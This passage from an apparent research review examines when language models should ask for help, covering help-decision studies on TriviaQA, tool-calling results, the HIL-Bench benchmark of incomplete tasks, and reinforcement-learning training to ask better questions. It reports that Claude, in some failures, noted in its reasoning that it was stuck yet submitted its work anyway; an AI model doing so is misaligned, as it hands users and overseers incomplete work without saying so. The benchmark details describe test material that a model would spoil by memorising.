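You et al. also had a simple program make the decision instead of the model. Eight models answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions, with Qwen3-32B as the expert, and the program applied the rule to the stored answers. Averaged over 18 sets of terms, the program's decisions scored 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own, with the same answers available to both.

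A second version of the program ignored the individual questions and used one accuracy figure per model, taken from a separate set of questions. Under any given terms, it therefore either always asked for help or never did. It gained 0.185 to 0.276 points. Question-level confidence did no better than this with any of the eight models and slightly worse with some.

This is a serious challenge to labels for individual questions, because a developer can get one accuracy figure with far less work. But the test was not very favourable to question-level information. Seven of the 18 sets of terms were so extreme that the rule chose the same action at any level of confidence. The confidence scores came from asking each model to rate itself from 0 to 9, not from repeated answers. One model's calibrated score was the same on every question.

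The choice of helper may also explain the result. Qwen3-32B was right on only 64% of the questions and probably struggled with many of the same ones as the smaller models. Suppose an easy question has p = 0.7 and h = 0.9, and a hard one has p = 0.1 and h = 0.3. The helper adds 0.2 in both cases, so the right decision is the same, and knowing which question is hard doesn't help. Kadavath and colleagues found that much of what a model predicts about itself is general difficulty, so this pattern is likely whenever the helper is another language model.

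The tool-calling results show the opposite case. A program that had only one accuracy figure could do no better than the last column of the table for Xu and colleagues' study, and the models with a trained-in threshold beat that column in all six rows, by 1.6 to 12.4 points per 100 questions. On TriviaQA, even untrained models gained 6.5 and 12.3 points when a program called the search engine on questions where their sampled answers disagreed. The researchers searched for the best disagreement threshold, which somewhat inflates those gains. Their search engine led to correct answers on about 95% of the questions, so it helped mostly on those the model didn't know.

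Per-question labels therefore seem worth the effort when the helper is strong where the model is weak and the price of help is neither trivial nor prohibitive. Any labelling method for help requests should have to beat a baseline that uses only one accuracy figure per model.

### When the task itself is incomplete

A model can also need help when more knowledge would not be enough. If a user asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without defining "quick", the model needs to know what the user meant. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five such gaps in the information the model is given. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictory instructions.

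The agent can ask a simulated person questions. A language model compares each question with a list of the gaps and supplies the missing information if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The benchmark scores the questions with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that target a real gap) and recall (the share of gaps the agent resolves). An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four gaps out of five has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

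A test of past failures would give the wrong label here, because the tasks were chosen from those the best models usually solve when they have all the information. A knowledge test on the complete versions would mark most of them "known" and train the agent to go ahead without asking. Testing the incomplete versions would reveal the failures, since agents solved at most 5% of them without asking, but the label "unknown" doesn't identify what is missing or who has it. Passing the task to a stronger model wouldn't help, because h is close to 0 for every helper except the person who set the task.

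Many of the gaps also appear only after the model has started working. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A label attached to the opening request would therefore come too early, as would a single label for a whole household task in KnowSelf.

In the original results, from spring 2026, agents solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had full information, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. In 45% of one category of its failures, Claude stated in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

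Newer agents do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3 and Grok 4.7 scored 76.0 on the live ranking in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. The ranking's score is unlabeled, but the improvement is so large that the original figures are almost certainly out of date.

How readily an agent asks also depends on the software around the model. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding tools and then added strong instructions to ask. With those instructions, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex went from solving 7% of the tasks to 53%, while Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code went from 3% to only 15%. A change in wording that helped one tool could make another worse.

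Training can improve this kind of asking too. The benchmark paper describes training Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps found. Both Ask-F1 and the share of tasks solved rose on new tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on programming tasks, and vice versa. The reward was based on a list of gaps that people had put into the tasks, so unlike a knowledge label, it would be the same for every model.
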